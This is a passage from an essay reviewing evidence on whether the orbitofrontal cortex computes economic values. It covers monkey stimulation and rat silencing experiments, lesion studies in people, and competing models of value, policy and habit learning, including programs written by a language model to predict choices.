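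Experiments on monkeys also found signals that are not obviously about value. In one, a monkey followed an instruction to look either at the same target as last time or at the other one. OFC activity at the end of the trial depended on the target the monkey had just chosen, which it needed to remember for the next trial. In another, monkeys played a version of rock-paper-scissors and then saw what they would have won with each of the other moves. OFC cells responded to the rewards the monkeys had missed as well as to those they received.

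Padoa-Schioppa and Cai argue that the first result fits their theory, because a target can count as a kind of good and the cells may represent which good the monkey chose. They may be right, but this broad definition of a good weakens their theory. If "good" can mean any object or place that matters in a task, then the task-map account describes much the same representation.

The two accounts make different predictions about equally good outcomes. A map has to distinguish two drops of grape juice from six of apple because they are different outcomes, while a pure value signal should treat them alike. Taste cells distinguish them and chosen value cells do not, so each theory explains one group well. Value could be one of the features that the map records, but the chosen value cells would still represent a quantity on a common scale.

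The accounts also differ about what the OFC is for. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* notes that models built from value cells like those in the OFC can produce value-based decisions. Such cells would therefore be sufficient for making these decisions, but this doesn't show that the brain uses them to do so. If the OFC's function is to identify the state, its value signals might be by-products, or might help an animal learn about outcomes without being used to make the choice.

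### Value cells in a trained network

Because it is hard to establish what cells are for by recording them, some researchers train artificial networks and see which types of cells develop. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Aldo Battista and colleagues, including Padoa-Schioppa, trained networks of 256 simulated neurons to choose between goods. They did not give the networks the worth of each good or assign a role to any neuron. Each network received only the amount and probability of each offer and signals about the task. Its reward was the amount it obtained multiplied by a fixed worth for that good, for example 3 for one good and 1 for another.

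All 20 main networks learned to choose the better offer more than 90% of the time and developed units that resembled offer value, chosen value and choice cells. Offer value signals peaked first, then chosen value signals, then choice signals. At the peak, 40 to 50% of the units followed one of the main quantities, which Battista and colleagues describe as consistent with real recordings. The threshold was low, however, because a unit counted if a quantity explained just 0.5% of the variation in its activity. Most units responded to a mixture of quantities, and only a small, specialized group was selective for one.

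When the researchers removed the connections among the networks' 256 units, the networks could no longer choose, but the incoming connections still produced signals related to value. Valuation and comparison were therefore separate steps, as in the good-based model. The networks stored each good's value in the strength of its incoming connections. Across 50 networks trained with different values for one good, the strength of that good's connections accounted for 84% of the variation in the value implied by the networks' choices.

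In another test, ten networks learned from offers in which amount and probability never varied together, and they still chose well when both varied. Battista and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks had learned to multiply the two. But a network using Piantadosi and Hayden's heuristic would also choose well between new gambles of this kind, so the choices alone don't prove that the networks multiplied. The signals from the incoming connections are direct evidence that the networks combined amount and probability, because they fitted the product of the two better than the sum.

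These results show that a fairly realistic circuit *can* choose by computing and comparing values, and that it can learn to do so from rewards alone. They are weaker evidence that real OFC cells do the same, for two reasons. First, the task rewarded networks for maximizing the product of worth, amount and probability, so any successful network had to become sensitive to that product. Second, each network had a critic, which learned to predict the coming reward from the activity of the same 256 units that guided the choice. Once a network has chosen an offer, the expected reward is the chosen value, so training the critic directly favored unit activity that represents chosen value. Training a network without a critic, or on a task that a simple heuristic can solve, would show whether chosen value units still appear.

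The networks learned through an algorithm that adjusts their policy directly, the kind of learning Hayden and Niv propose as an alternative to value. So cells that look like value cells can develop in a policy learner. Supporters of neural utility can answer that the policy learner ended up computing values, which suggests that a policy flexible enough to handle new offers may need to compute them.

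Unlike real monkeys, the networks had no signal for thirst or satiety. They stored the worth of each good in their connections, so the value a network assigned to grape juice could not fall after it received a lot of juice unless further training changed those connections. The OFC cells that Pastor-Bernier and colleagues recorded did track such changes in value, so the real circuit must receive information that this model leaves out.

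The model does make a testable prediction. Some of its units fired less as value rose, although all the incoming connections were excitatory. Inhibition within the network produced these responses, and choices became much less accurate when the researchers silenced these units. Battista and colleagues expect that silencing the corresponding cells in an animal would have the same effect.

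## Whether changing the value signals changes choices

To test a prediction like the one Battista and colleagues make, researchers have to interfere with cells in a living brain. Shi (2021) points out in *Causal Function and Bias Correlation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in Economic Choices* that even genuine value signals might serve some behaviour other than choice, or might originate in another region.

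The value theory predicts that interfering with value signals will shift choices in a particular direction and by a particular amount. Showing only that choices change isn't enough, since a head injury could change them too. Choices that become more random are weaker evidence than the predicted shift, because poor eyesight, memory or motivation could have the same effect.

### Stimulating value cells in monkeys

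Vision researchers had done this kind of test by 1990. In one visual area, cells that respond to the same direction of motion lie together in columns. A weak current in one column made monkeys more likely to report motion in that column's direction. The OFC has no such columns. Cells for grape juice and cells for apple juice lie side by side, so a current excites both.

Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, avoided this problem with an idea from Katherine Conen, then a graduate student in Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory. Offer value cells adjust their firing to the range of offers, so each extra pulse represents more value when the range is wider. A current that adds the same number of pulses to both groups of cells should therefore bias choices toward the juice with the wider range of values.

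Suppose that one drop of grape is worth three of apple, that each group's firing rises by 20 pulses per second from its smallest offer to its largest, and that the current adds one pulse per second to each group. Values are in drops of apple.

| Largest offers | Value added to grape | Value added to apple | Apple drops that now match one drop of grape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 grape, 8 apple | 12/20 = 0.6 | 8/20 = 0.4 | 3 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 3.2 |
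| 2 grape, 10 apple | 6/20 = 0.3 | 10/20 = 0.5 | 3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 2.8 |

In general, the indifference point should move by

(δr/Δr) × (value range of grape − value range of apple)

where δr is the increase in firing that the current causes and Δr is the full range of firing.

The researchers tested two monkeys in 97 sessions. On about half the trials, they passed a current of 50 microamperes (millionths of an ampere) through the OFC for the one second the offers were on the screen. The monkeys' choices tended to shift towards the juice with the wider range. The correlation between the shift and the difference in ranges was 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other. The animals also responded faster, as they normally did when the juice they chose was worth more.

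The direction of the shift is good evidence for the theory, because a current that merely confused the monkeys probably would not favour different juices in different sessions. The evidence about its size is weaker. Differences in range explained only about 28% of the variation between sessions in one monkey and 8% in the other. The researchers also did not know how much the current raised the firing of the value cells, so they could predict that the shift would grow with the difference in ranges, but not how large it would be.

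A referee quoted in the paper's *Peer Review File* (2020) suggested another explanation for the shift. The juice with the wider range might also be the one the monkey usually chose, so a monkey that couldn't process the offers might fall back on its usual choice. The researchers found that a juice's range was correlated with how often the monkey chose it. But when they analyzed only the 31 sessions in which the monkeys had chosen the two juices about equally often, the shift remained and was, if anything, larger.

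The experiment can't distinguish a cell that measures the value of grape juice from one that measures its amount and adjusts to the range of amounts, because both would produce the same shift. The recordings by Pastor-Bernier and colleagues are better evidence on that point, because responses changed as monkeys tired of a juice. Together, the two studies make a fairly strong case that signals that follow value can influence a monkey's choice.

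### Stronger and weaker currents

In a second experiment, the monkeys saw the two offers one after the other. A current of at least 100 microamperes during the first offer made them favour the second, and the same current during the second offer made them favour the first. Shi suggests that strong currents "hijack" some cells, so that their output no longer depends on what is on offer. Suppose the juice on the screen is worth 6, and the current hijacks a fifth of the cells for each juice. The remaining cells signal a value of only 4.8. The hijacked cells add the same amount to both juices' signals, so their effects cancel out and the juice on the screen loses 1.2 relative to the other.

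Another possible explanation is that cells already firing fast for the juice on the screen respond less to the current than cells for the absent juice. A referee objected that this conflicts with the straight-line responses the researchers had assumed when predicting the effect of range. The researchers answered that a strong current might push cells beyond their normal range, but conceded that this was at best a partial explanation. The results at 50 microamperes are more convincing because the researchers predicted the effect from earlier recordings and designed the experiment to test that prediction.

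The strong current also made choices more random, but only when the monkeys received it during the second offer. They could compare the juices only once they had seen both, so the current may have disrupted the comparison. But strong currents can also excite nerve fibres that pass near the electrode on their way to other regions, so Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa tried currents of only 5 to 15 microamperes in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022).

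| Current, in microamperes | Main effects |
|---|---|
| 5–15 | More random choices if given during the second offer |
| 25 | Weak shift towards the juice with the wider range |
| 50 | Clearer shift towards the juice with the wider range, and some bias towards the offer not on the screen |
| 100 or more | Strong bias towards the offer not on the screen, and more random choices if given during the second offer |

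The weak current did not change the relative value of the juices. When the monkeys received it during the first offer, its only detectable effect on choices was a slight bias towards the second. If it had made the value signals noisier, choices should have become more random in that case too. The monkeys also did not make more errors, respond more slowly or repeat their previous choices more often. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the OFC helps to compare values. This counts against models in which only motor areas compare them, but it fits both the good-based model and Cisek's distributed consensus model.

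The result does not show what the OFC compares, because disrupting a heuristic that compared flavours and amounts separately could also make choices more random. Oddly, weak and strong currents had this effect but intermediate ones did not. The researchers speculate that the weakest currents mainly excite inhibitory cells, which upsets the balance of the circuit, but they have not tested this.

### Silencing the OFC in rats

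If the OFC is where animals compute and compare values, they should choose badly without it. Researchers can test this in rats with *optogenetics*, using a virus to give neurons a light-sensitive protein, then shining light through an implanted fibre to silence the cells for a few seconds at a time. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2017), in *Lateral orbitofrontal inactivation dissociates devaluation-sensitive behavior and economic choice*, silenced the outer part of the OFC while rats chose between foods. Silencing it stopped the rats from adjusting their responses to a cue after its food had lost value, but did not change their choices between foods.

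Human imaging studies often find value signals nearer the midline, so the team may have silenced the wrong part. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment there with six rats. A rat put its nose in a port and saw a symbol on each of two touchscreens. Each symbol's shape indicated the flavour of the pellets, such as banana or bacon, and its segments indicated their number. The rat then touched the screen it preferred. The laser was on for half the trials. In some sessions the researchers blocked the fibre so that no light reached the brain.

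The light had no detectable effect on three measures:

- Relative value: with the fibre open, one pellet of the preferred food was worth about 1.65 of the other whether the laser was on or off. The researchers calculate that they would have detected a change of about a tenth.
- Randomness: the rats chose just as reliably as before.
- Transitivity: the rats' rates of exchange between three foods were as consistent with one another as before.

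A result like this is convincing only if the light silenced the cells. The journal eLife at first rejected the paper, mainly because the reviewers thought the rats had had only two or three weeks to produce the protein before the test. Gardner and colleagues appealed and explained that they had waited seven or eight weeks, and that the light had no effect early, midway or late in the eight weeks of testing. They had also shown that light reduced firing in slices of the rats' brains. In another task, where each further pellet required more lever presses, the rats gave up sooner when the light was on. One reviewer thought this effect was rather small, but it shows that the light could change behaviour that depends on value.

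Another reviewer objected that the rats had practised these choices for a long time, while earlier studies had suggested that the medial OFC matters mainly when the options are new or changing. The controls could not rule out this explanation. The researchers checked the first few trials of each session, when a rat might not have seen that pair of foods for weeks, and again found no effect, but they agreed that this was not a fair test of the idea.

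### New pairs and changed values

The same laboratory later tested new and changed options. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Value Integration during Economic Choice Is Regulated by Orbitofrontal Cortex*, changed the value of a food by letting rats eat it before they chose. The rats' preferences changed immediately, but silencing the OFC disrupted the change.

Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues (2020), in *Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference*, compared how rats chose between familiar pairs of foods in new amounts and between new pairings of familiar foods. The rats coped well with new amounts, even when the lateral OFC was silenced. They had some difficulty at first with new pairings, and silencing the lateral OFC made that difficulty worse. NIDA, the American research institute where the team works, concludes in *Hot Off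 the Press* (2020) that the OFC is needed to combine or update mental maps of the world, but not to use an established one.

An experiment on monkeys suggests a similar division of labour. In *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*, researchers temporarily inactivated one of two neighbouring parts of the OFC, either before or after five monkeys had eaten their fill of one food. The monkeys needed the back part while they were eating, to learn that the food was now worth less, but not when they later chose between foods. They needed the front part when choosing. Since Ballesta and colleagues stimulated the same general region, their results may combine the effects of two areas with different functions.

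### The pathway from the OFC to the striatum

Other experiments on rodents did find that ordinary choices depend on the OFC. In mice, silencing it made choices more random, and the animals relied more on repeating their last choice or licking on the same side. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* reports a similar experiment in rats, which chose between pictures that stood for various amounts of blackcurrant or lemon water. The rats had learned what each picture meant by seeing it alone, and they saw pictures in pairs only in the test sessions.

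When the researchers silenced the OFC, the rats chose the larger drink less often and took longer over easy choices. Their flavour preferences also became unrelated to their usual ones. Silencing the dorsomedial striatum, a region that helps animals act to reach a goal, had the same effect on choices between amounts but left flavour preferences intact. Silencing only the fibres that run from the OFC to the striatum produced the same pattern. Silencing either of two other candidate regions had no effect.

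The researchers also recorded from both regions and used the activity to predict which side a rat would pick. When the rat chose the larger drink, this predictive signal appeared in the OFC about 24 milliseconds before the striatum. When the rat chose wrongly, it tended to appear in the striatum first. Together with the effect of silencing the pathway, this suggests that the OFC sends the striatum information needed for good choices.

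But that information may not be a value, because the signals in both regions mostly reflected where the drinks were and which side the rat would choose. This fits the action-based model better than the good-based one. When the researchers silenced the OFC in a control task with one picture and no choice, rats still responded faster to pictures of larger drinks. So without the OFC they could still recall roughly how good each drink was, but they had trouble using that knowledge to choose.

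### People with frontal damage

The evidence in people comes mostly from strokes, tumours and other injuries. In 2007 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found that people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobes, the area that includes the medial OFC, were less consistent than others in simple preferences that involved no risk. In 2011 Nathalie Camille, Fellows, Joseph Kable and colleagues found that people with this damage were more likely to violate GARP.

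This is evidence that the area helps people choose *as if* they were maximizing utility, but it doesn't show how. A person whose values were intact but noisy would also violate GARP more often. In 2022 Linda Yu, Jason Dana and Kable tried to separate these possibilities by having people make the same choices many times. People with ventromedial damage changed their choices more often, but their choices were still compatible with transitive preferences that varied from moment to moment.

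So the damage seems to make preferences less stable without destroying them. This supports Wu and Glimcher's idea of a noisy value signal, but it counts against the view that people compare values only in this area. However, injuries of this kind spread across several regions and the fibres between them, and the brain may have had years to adapt.

### Why the results conflict

The monkey experiments show that signals in the OFC can change a choice, and the rat experiments of 2017 and 2018 show that some choices do not need them. Part of the conflict disappears because a signal can influence a choice that could be made without it. Similarly, a driver may follow her satnav into a wrong turning on a route she could drive without it. Stimulating the OFC is like giving the satnav false directions, and silencing it is like switching the satnav off. This does not explain why the experiments that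 silenced the OFC disagree with each other.

A difference between species can't explain that disagreement, since both sides include results from rats. It might still explain why monkeys' OFC cells respond to goods and rodents' cells respond largely to locations. If so, Padoa-Schioppa could keep the good-based model for primates, and the rat results would be harder to use against it. But the direct evidence for the model would then come mainly from monkeys choosing between drinks. Padoa-Schioppa told WashU Medicine that the same circuit probably helps people decide whom to marry, and none of these experiments comes close to testing that.

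The Stanford team behind the pathway study thinks practice explains the earlier failures, because rats that have seen the same pairs many times may choose out of habit. This would support Hayden and Niv's view that brains usually rely on learned policies. However, habits tied to familiar offers would not help a rat choose between new amounts, and Gardner's rats did that well without the OFC. They must have stored something more general, such as a rate of exchange between two foods or a value for each. Practice may therefore let other brain areas make the choice while still using value.

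Gardner and colleagues favour redundancy, the idea that several circuits can each support a choice. This fits Cisek's distributed consensus model and counts against a single bottleneck through which every value must pass. Redundancy would be compatible with a common currency represented in several places.

The data also limit the possible kinds of redundancy. Suppose the brain averaged n equally noisy, independent copies of a value, and this noise were the only source of randomness in choice. Silencing one copy would increase the noise by a factor of √(n/(n − 1)), which is 41% for two copies. The confidence interval in the medial OFC experiment excluded an increase of more than about 10%, so there would have to be about six copies or more, unless the light silenced only part of one. Alternatively, another circuit might take over completely when the OFC fails. The best test would be to silence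 several regions at once, because otherwise a supporter of redundancy can explain any failure to change choices by pointing to another region.

The explanation that fits the most results is that animals need the OFC when they have to work out a value afresh. This would explain why silencing it affected rats' choices after they had eaten their fill of a food and when they met a new pair, but not when they had practised the choice. It supports the view that the brain plans with a learned model, since a planner has to recalculate when its needs or options change. It is also compatible with Hayden and Niv's position, since they deny only that the brain computes values by default. It fits least well with the original good-based model, in which OFC cells compute the values for every choice between goods.

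The Stanford results fit this explanation only partly. The rats had not practised choosing between pairs before the test, but they then faced the same 15 combinations for up to 600 trials per session. Silencing the OFC impaired even choices between three drops of juice and nothing, which hardly require calculation. If the OFC matters only for new values, the effect of silencing it should fade as the rats become familiar with the pairs. An experimenter could test this by silencing the OFC from the first choice onwards and following the same animals for several weeks.

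## Whether people and animals learn values or learn actions

Gardner's rats could still make practised choices without the OFC, so they must have stored what they had learned in another part of the brain. They could have stored how good each option is, a preference for one action over another, or a habit that contains no record of reward. All three can produce the same choices, so experimenters have had to design tasks in which they lead to different ones.

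### Learning from the option not taken

Hayden and Niv support their case for policy learning with two studies in which people also saw what they would have got by choosing differently. One, *Signals in human striatum are appropriate for policy update* (Li and Daw, 2011), scanned people as they chose repeatedly between two options. After each choice, the screen showed the money they had won and the money they had passed up. The two options' chances of reward varied independently, so a high chance for one did not imply a low chance for the other.

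Suppose someone chooses A after learning that A and B each give a reward of 1 about half the time. A value learner compares A's reward with the 0.5 it expected. A learner that stores only a preference for A over B can use the difference between A's reward and B's.

| What pays | Error for A's value | Signal for the preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| Both | +0.5 | 0 |
| Only A | +0.5 | +1 |
| Only B | −0.5 | −1 |
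| Neither | −0.5 | 0 |

When a person chooses A over B, the reward B would have given doesn't affect the prediction error for A's value, but it lowers the signal that updates the preference for A over B. Li and Daw found that activity in the striatum behaved like the preference signal, rising with the reward a person received and falling with the reward she had passed up. Activity also did not depend on how much reward she expected, although a value prediction error should be smaller when she expected more. They concluded that the signal trains relative preferences between actions.

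*Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* also reports that striatal activity rose with the difference between the two outcomes. Unlike in the other study, though, activity was lower when people had expected a larger difference, which suggests that they were learning a relative *value*. If A is rewarded 30 percentage points more often than B, a relative value settles at 0.3, while a preference learned without subtracting an expectation keeps growing for as long as A does better. The relative value therefore stores how much better A is, which the preference need not do. Both studies found a relative signal, but their results differ on whether the brain could learn a magnitude from it.

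### Preferring a loss to a gain

Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, had 28 people learn to choose between symbols shown in fixed pairs. In a winning pair, one symbol paid 50 cents 75% of the time and the other 25%. In a losing pair, one symbol cost 50 cents 25% of the time and the other 75%. For half of the pairs, people also saw the outcome of the symbol they had not chosen. Afterwards they chose between symbols in every possible pairing, without feedback.

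Among the symbols with full feedback, people more often picked the one that lost 25% of the time than the one that won 25% of the time. The first costs 12.5 cents on average, and the second earns 12.5 cents. Someone who had stored each symbol's average outcome should have favoured the second.

Hayden and Niv take this as evidence of policy learning, because the first symbol had been the right choice in its pair and the second had been the wrong one. But Palminteri and colleagues found that past choices don't explain the results either. In the test, people chose the symbol that won 75% of the time more often than the one that lost 25% of the time, although they had chosen the two about equally often during learning.

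Their own explanation is that people learn an average outcome for each pair and subtract it before updating a symbol's value. The average is 25 cents for a winning pair and −25 cents for a losing pair. In the fitted model, people had learned about two thirds of this average by the end of the full-feedback trials, which gives the values in the last column.

| Symbol | Average outcome, in cents | Minus the pair's average | Minus two thirds of it |
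|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 75% of the time | 37.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 |
| Wins 25% of the time | 12.5 | −12.5 | −4.2 |
| Loses 25% of the time | −12.5 | 12.5 | 4.2 |
| Loses 75% of the time | −37.5 | −12.5 | −20.8 |

The last column ranks the frequent win above the small loss, and the small loss above the small gain, as people did. This doesn't rule out every policy learner, because an actor–critic learner also compares outcomes with an expectation for the situation and can end up with different weights for two actions that it takes equally often. Palminteri and colleagues say this kind of learning inspired their model.

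Subtracting the average outcome helps people learn to avoid losses. Someone who avoids a loss gets nothing, which isn't a reward on an absolute scale, so a learner that uses absolute values should get better at winning than at avoiding losses. But people learned both equally well. Compared with an expected loss of 25 cents, getting nothing is a gain of 25 cents, which can reinforce the choice that led to it.

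Stored values of this kind are not a common currency, because a 4 from one pair doesn't mean the same as a 4 from another. But the learner still needs to know that winning 50 cents is better than nothing and that losing 50 cents is worse. The result is therefore evidence against a single scale for the values of actions, but it leaves open whether the brain has one for outcomes.

### Working memory and habit

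Both studies assume that people gradually learn from reward, whether they store values or preferences. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, argues that even this assumption may be wrong. The paper analyses seven datasets covering 594 people, including children as young as eight and people with schizophrenia.

In six of the datasets, people saw pictures of things such as a cat or a cow, one at a time, and had to learn which of three keys was correct for each. The feedback was always truthful. Each block had two to six new pictures, and each picture came up 10 to 15 times. People made almost no mistakes after the first few attempts when a block had two pictures, but with six they improved gradually, as a learner does when it updates values a little at a time.

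Because there are three keys, people can make two different mistakes with each picture. Suppose the middle key is correct for the cow, and someone has pressed the left key twice and never pressed the right key. Each key's value and habit strength start at 1/3, and the learning rate is 0.1. If she learns values, the left key's value falls to 0.30 and then 0.27, so her next mistake should more often be the right key. If she learns a habit that grows with repetition, the left key's habit strength rises to 0.40 and then 0.46, so her next mistake should more often be the left key again.

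With few pictures, people mostly avoided the mistakes they had already made. This tendency disappeared in blocks of six pictures in four of the five datasets that included them. In two datasets, people's late mistakes in large blocks were even ones they had made more often than the alternative. Careless pressing can't explain this, because enough of it to hide a tendency to avoid past mistakes would also have made people much worse at finding the correct key.

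Earlier models of the task combined a value learner with working memory, which stores the latest result at once but soon loses it and holds only a few items. Someone who can hold three items relies on working memory half as much with six pictures as with three. Collins found that these models predicted too much avoidance of past mistakes with six pictures, even when the value learner ignored mistakes. Working memory still steers people away from mistakes a little with six pictures, so the slow process has to make them more likely to repeat those mistakes.

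The model that fitted best in all six datasets replaces the value learner with a habit that follows Miller and colleagues' rule, applied to each picture separately. Each key press, correct or not, moves the strength H of the link between that picture and that key a fraction α of the way towards 1. The same combination of working memory and habit also fitted best in the seventh dataset, in which 34 people received unreliable feedback, with the correct key earning a reward only 92% or 77% of the time.

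In the best-fitting model, a mistake still strengthens the habit, but possibly by less than a correct answer does, because α can be smaller after a mistake. The habit can therefore depend a little on reward, so Collins's description of it as neglecting outcomes is slightly too strong.

### How two processes can look like one

A habit that ignores reward can't find the best option, and a memory of the last result can't build up a lasting preference. Together they can do both. Suppose key A pays on 80% of presses and key B on 20%. Memory repeats the last press if it paid and switches if it did not. It therefore picks A 80% of the time, because A usually pays and B usually doesn't. The habit picks each key as often as the person pressed it in the previous block of trials. If memory and habit each make half of the choices, the averages are:

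| Block | Memory picks A | Habit picks A | The person picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| 2 | 80% | 65% | 73% |
| 3 | 80% | 73% | 76% |
| 4 | 80% | 76% | 78% |

The habit forms only by repeating choices that memory guided, so without memory, nothing would make it favour one key over the other. It still looks like value learning, because the person improves gradually and levels off at 80%, like someone slowly learning what the keys are worth. If A paid 60% of the time and B 40%, the habit would settle at 60%, so its strength seems to reflect the reward rate.

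In Collins's simulations of two-option tasks, the habit alone also performed at chance, but combined with memory it resembled a standard value learner. Most learning experiments offer only two options, so a person can't favor one mistake over another. A value model may fit such data well even if the person has no slowly learned values.

This seriously challenges the evidence for stored values, but it is a weaker challenge to the claim that the brain evaluates outcomes. The working memory in Collins's model learns from reward prediction errors, as a value learner does, but it learns and forgets faster and holds less. A person who remembers that the left key was wrong for the cow has stored how good that action was, if only for a short time. The task also had only two outcomes, correct and incorrect, so it couldn't have shown whether people value some rewards much more than others.

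Collins acknowledges that value learning might still occur but have little effect on behaviour in these tasks. A model with all three processes reproduced the pattern of mistakes, although including value learning did not improve the fit. In related experiments with a later test, when working memory could no longer help, choices fitted the standard account of reward learning. But a habit formed under the guidance of working memory could produce the same choices.

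### Learning what one knows to be irrelevant

*Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues, 2026) found that a reward can make people repeat an action that they know had nothing to do with it. This could not happen if slow learning ignored outcomes. On each trial, people chose between two coloured shapes, one on the left and one on the right. The colour determined the chance of winning a coin, and the side was random. Some people heard a story in which a wizard buys leaves of certain colours and the wind blows them to either side. Everyone had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting.

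The researchers looked at trials in which neither colour had been offered on the previous trial, so the last result was no guide to the current choice. In the first experiment, with 504 people, participants chose the same side again about 47% of the time after a reward and 44% of the time after no reward. The effect was small, but it did not fade when 158 other people practised for three days, and by one measure it grew. It was larger when the side determined the reward and the colour was irrelevant, with people repeating a colour 61% of the time after a reward and 47% of the time otherwise. Those who showed the effect most strongly also chose less accurately and earned less.

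A habit that took no account of reward would repeat the side equally often in both cases. Working memory is also a poor explanation, because the effect was stronger in people with less of it. The result is therefore good evidence that rewards change later choices automatically. It is weaker evidence that the brain stores *values*, the word in the paper's title, because a policy learner that raised the weight for "left" after each reward would behave the same way. Collins's habit would too, if it grew less after a failure than after a success.

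Rewards also matter outside the laboratory. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) examined how long 2,696 Twitter users waited between posts, treating Likes as rewards. Models that combined reward learning with habit fitted best. People tended to post again sooner after a post that got more Likes than their other recent posts, and none of the models without reward learning reproduced this. Frequent posters relied more on habit. However, the researchers could not control who got Likes, and a model of how *often* someone posts doesn't show whether that person stores values for different actions.

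### Models discovered by AI

Psychologists usually choose between a few models that they wrote themselves, so even the best one may be poor. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) had a large language model write and revise thousands of short programs that predict a subject's next choice. They kept programs that predicted well, then searched for simpler versions. Of the 58 programs they selected, 54 predicted choices better than the best hand-built models for the same data.

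| Subjects | What the programs store |
|---|---|
| People choosing among four keys | The latest reward from each key, a recent average reward, and a tendency to repeat |
| Monkeys choosing among three pictures | The average reward from each picture, and separately how new it is |
| Rats choosing between two ports | A number for each port, in several learning systems that affect one another |
| Fruit flies choosing between two odours | Values learned from prediction errors, at a rate that changes with experience |

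The programs for people support part of Collins's account. Suppose a key gives someone 80 points and then 40. An ordinary value learner with a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting estimate of 60 would raise its estimate to 70 and then lower it to 55, so the 80 would still raise the key's final value. In the programs, the 40 replaces the 80, and the values of the other three keys drift towards the recent average reward, which the 80 has raised. A higher latest reward should therefore make the person more likely to repeat the choice, but higher earlier rewards should make switching more likely. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the data, and the usual models do not predict it.

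The programs for rats fit less well with the idea that animals learn only a relative preference. A single number could represent how much a rat prefers the left port to the right, but these programs stored a number for each port, which allows the number for the neglected port to fade on its own. The numbers could be either values or the weights of a policy.

In the monkey experiment, a new picture sometimes replaced a familiar one. Earlier models gave the new picture a bonus in the same units as juice, which wore off as the monkey learned what reward the picture brought. These models underestimated how strongly monkeys were drawn to new pictures at first. The discovered programs did better because they let the effect of novelty fade at its own rate. Kasenberg and colleagues take this as evidence against a common currency for novelty and reward. That conclusion seems too strong. The finding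 shows that the brain tracks novelty and reward separately, but both affect the same choice, so the brain has to combine them somewhere and could still do so on a common scale.

The language model was trained on the scientific literature and took variable names from it, so a variable called a "q-value" in a program it wrote is not evidence that the brain contains one. Kasenberg and colleagues regard the programs as hypotheses to test in new experiments.

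### Prediction errors about actions

Collins's habit rule has the same form as learning from reward, with 1 − H in place of the reward prediction error. This error measures how unexpected an action was, given the animal's habits. If a mouse turns left at a sound when the habit has strength 0.1, the error is 0.9. After long practice, when the strength is 0.9, the error is 0.1, whether or not the mouse gets a reward.

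In 2025 Greenstreet and colleagues reported that some dopamine neurons carry such a signal, which they call an *action prediction error*. Their mice learned to go left or right according to a sound. Dopamine activity in the tail (rear end) of the striatum followed the mice's movements as the habit rule predicts, and interfering with it affected learning without acting like a reward. An animal can't learn to seek rewards from action prediction errors alone, because they strengthen bad actions as readily as good ones. Greenstreet and colleagues think that the mouse first learns what to do from reward prediction errors in other parts of the striatum, and that the action signal then makes the response stable.

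This gives the habit rule a possible mechanism in the brain. But slower learning from reward guides the habit in the mice, whereas working memory guides it in Collins's model.

Other recordings suggest that the brain also learns values of actions. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* reports that dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region linked to habits, most closely resembled prediction errors for the values of actions. In people, *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain* found both signals that fit an actor–critic learner and signals that update the value of each action. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, however, proposes that dopamine in mice controls how fast a policy changes, and that policy learning doesn't need dopamine to signal whether an outcome was better or worse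 than expected. A dopamine signal in one region therefore may not show which kind of learning guides an animal's choices overall.

### From symbols to menus

In most of these experiments, the options are symbols or keys that have no value apart from the outcomes that have followed them, so people can rely only on their experience. A diner who reads about a dish she has never ordered has no policy weight or habit for it, so she has to rely on the description. Collins's results are therefore weak evidence against the good-based model, which is mainly about choices like the diner's.

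Hayden and Niv extend policy learning to options that are described to people. They point out that people choose inconsistently even between gambles whose odds are written out, when trying the other gamble would teach them nothing. A policy that sets the probability of choosing each gamble would explain this, but so would the noisy value signals that Wu and Glimcher propose.

People in the study by Palminteri and colleagues preferred a 25% chance of losing 50 cents to a 25% chance of winning 50 cents. They made this mistake because they had to use what they had learned in one setting to choose in another. Hardly anyone would make it if they had read the odds. The mistake is good evidence that learning doesn't automatically put every option on one scale, but it doesn't show that people can't use one when they know what the options offer.

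Even in repeated tasks, people don't rely only on stored results. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, used a game in which each first choice usually led to one second stage but occasionally to another. Suppose someone chooses A, lands by an unlikely route in the stage that usually follows B, and wins. Someone relying only on stored results would tend to choose A again, but someone planning ahead would choose B, which is more likely to lead back to the winning stage. People's choices showed both influences, and so did activity in the ventral striatum, where the researchers had expected prediction errors based only on stored results.

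How much people plan also depends on how well they understand the task. Ben-Artzi and colleagues cite Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare's finding that explaining the rules through a clear story greatly reduced the influence of model-free learning in games like this one. Experiments with abstract symbols and brief instructions may therefore lead researchers to overestimate how much people rely on stored results when choosing between options they understand.

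The learning results apply much better to choices that people make repeatedly, such as what to have for breakfast. They may also matter indirectly when someone considers a new dish on a menu. A diner can imagine a new mushroom soup only because she has eaten mushrooms before. If she learned to like mushrooms in a canteen where everything else was worse, her brain may have recorded how good they were compared with the other food there, and her careful judgement of the soup would start from that comparison.
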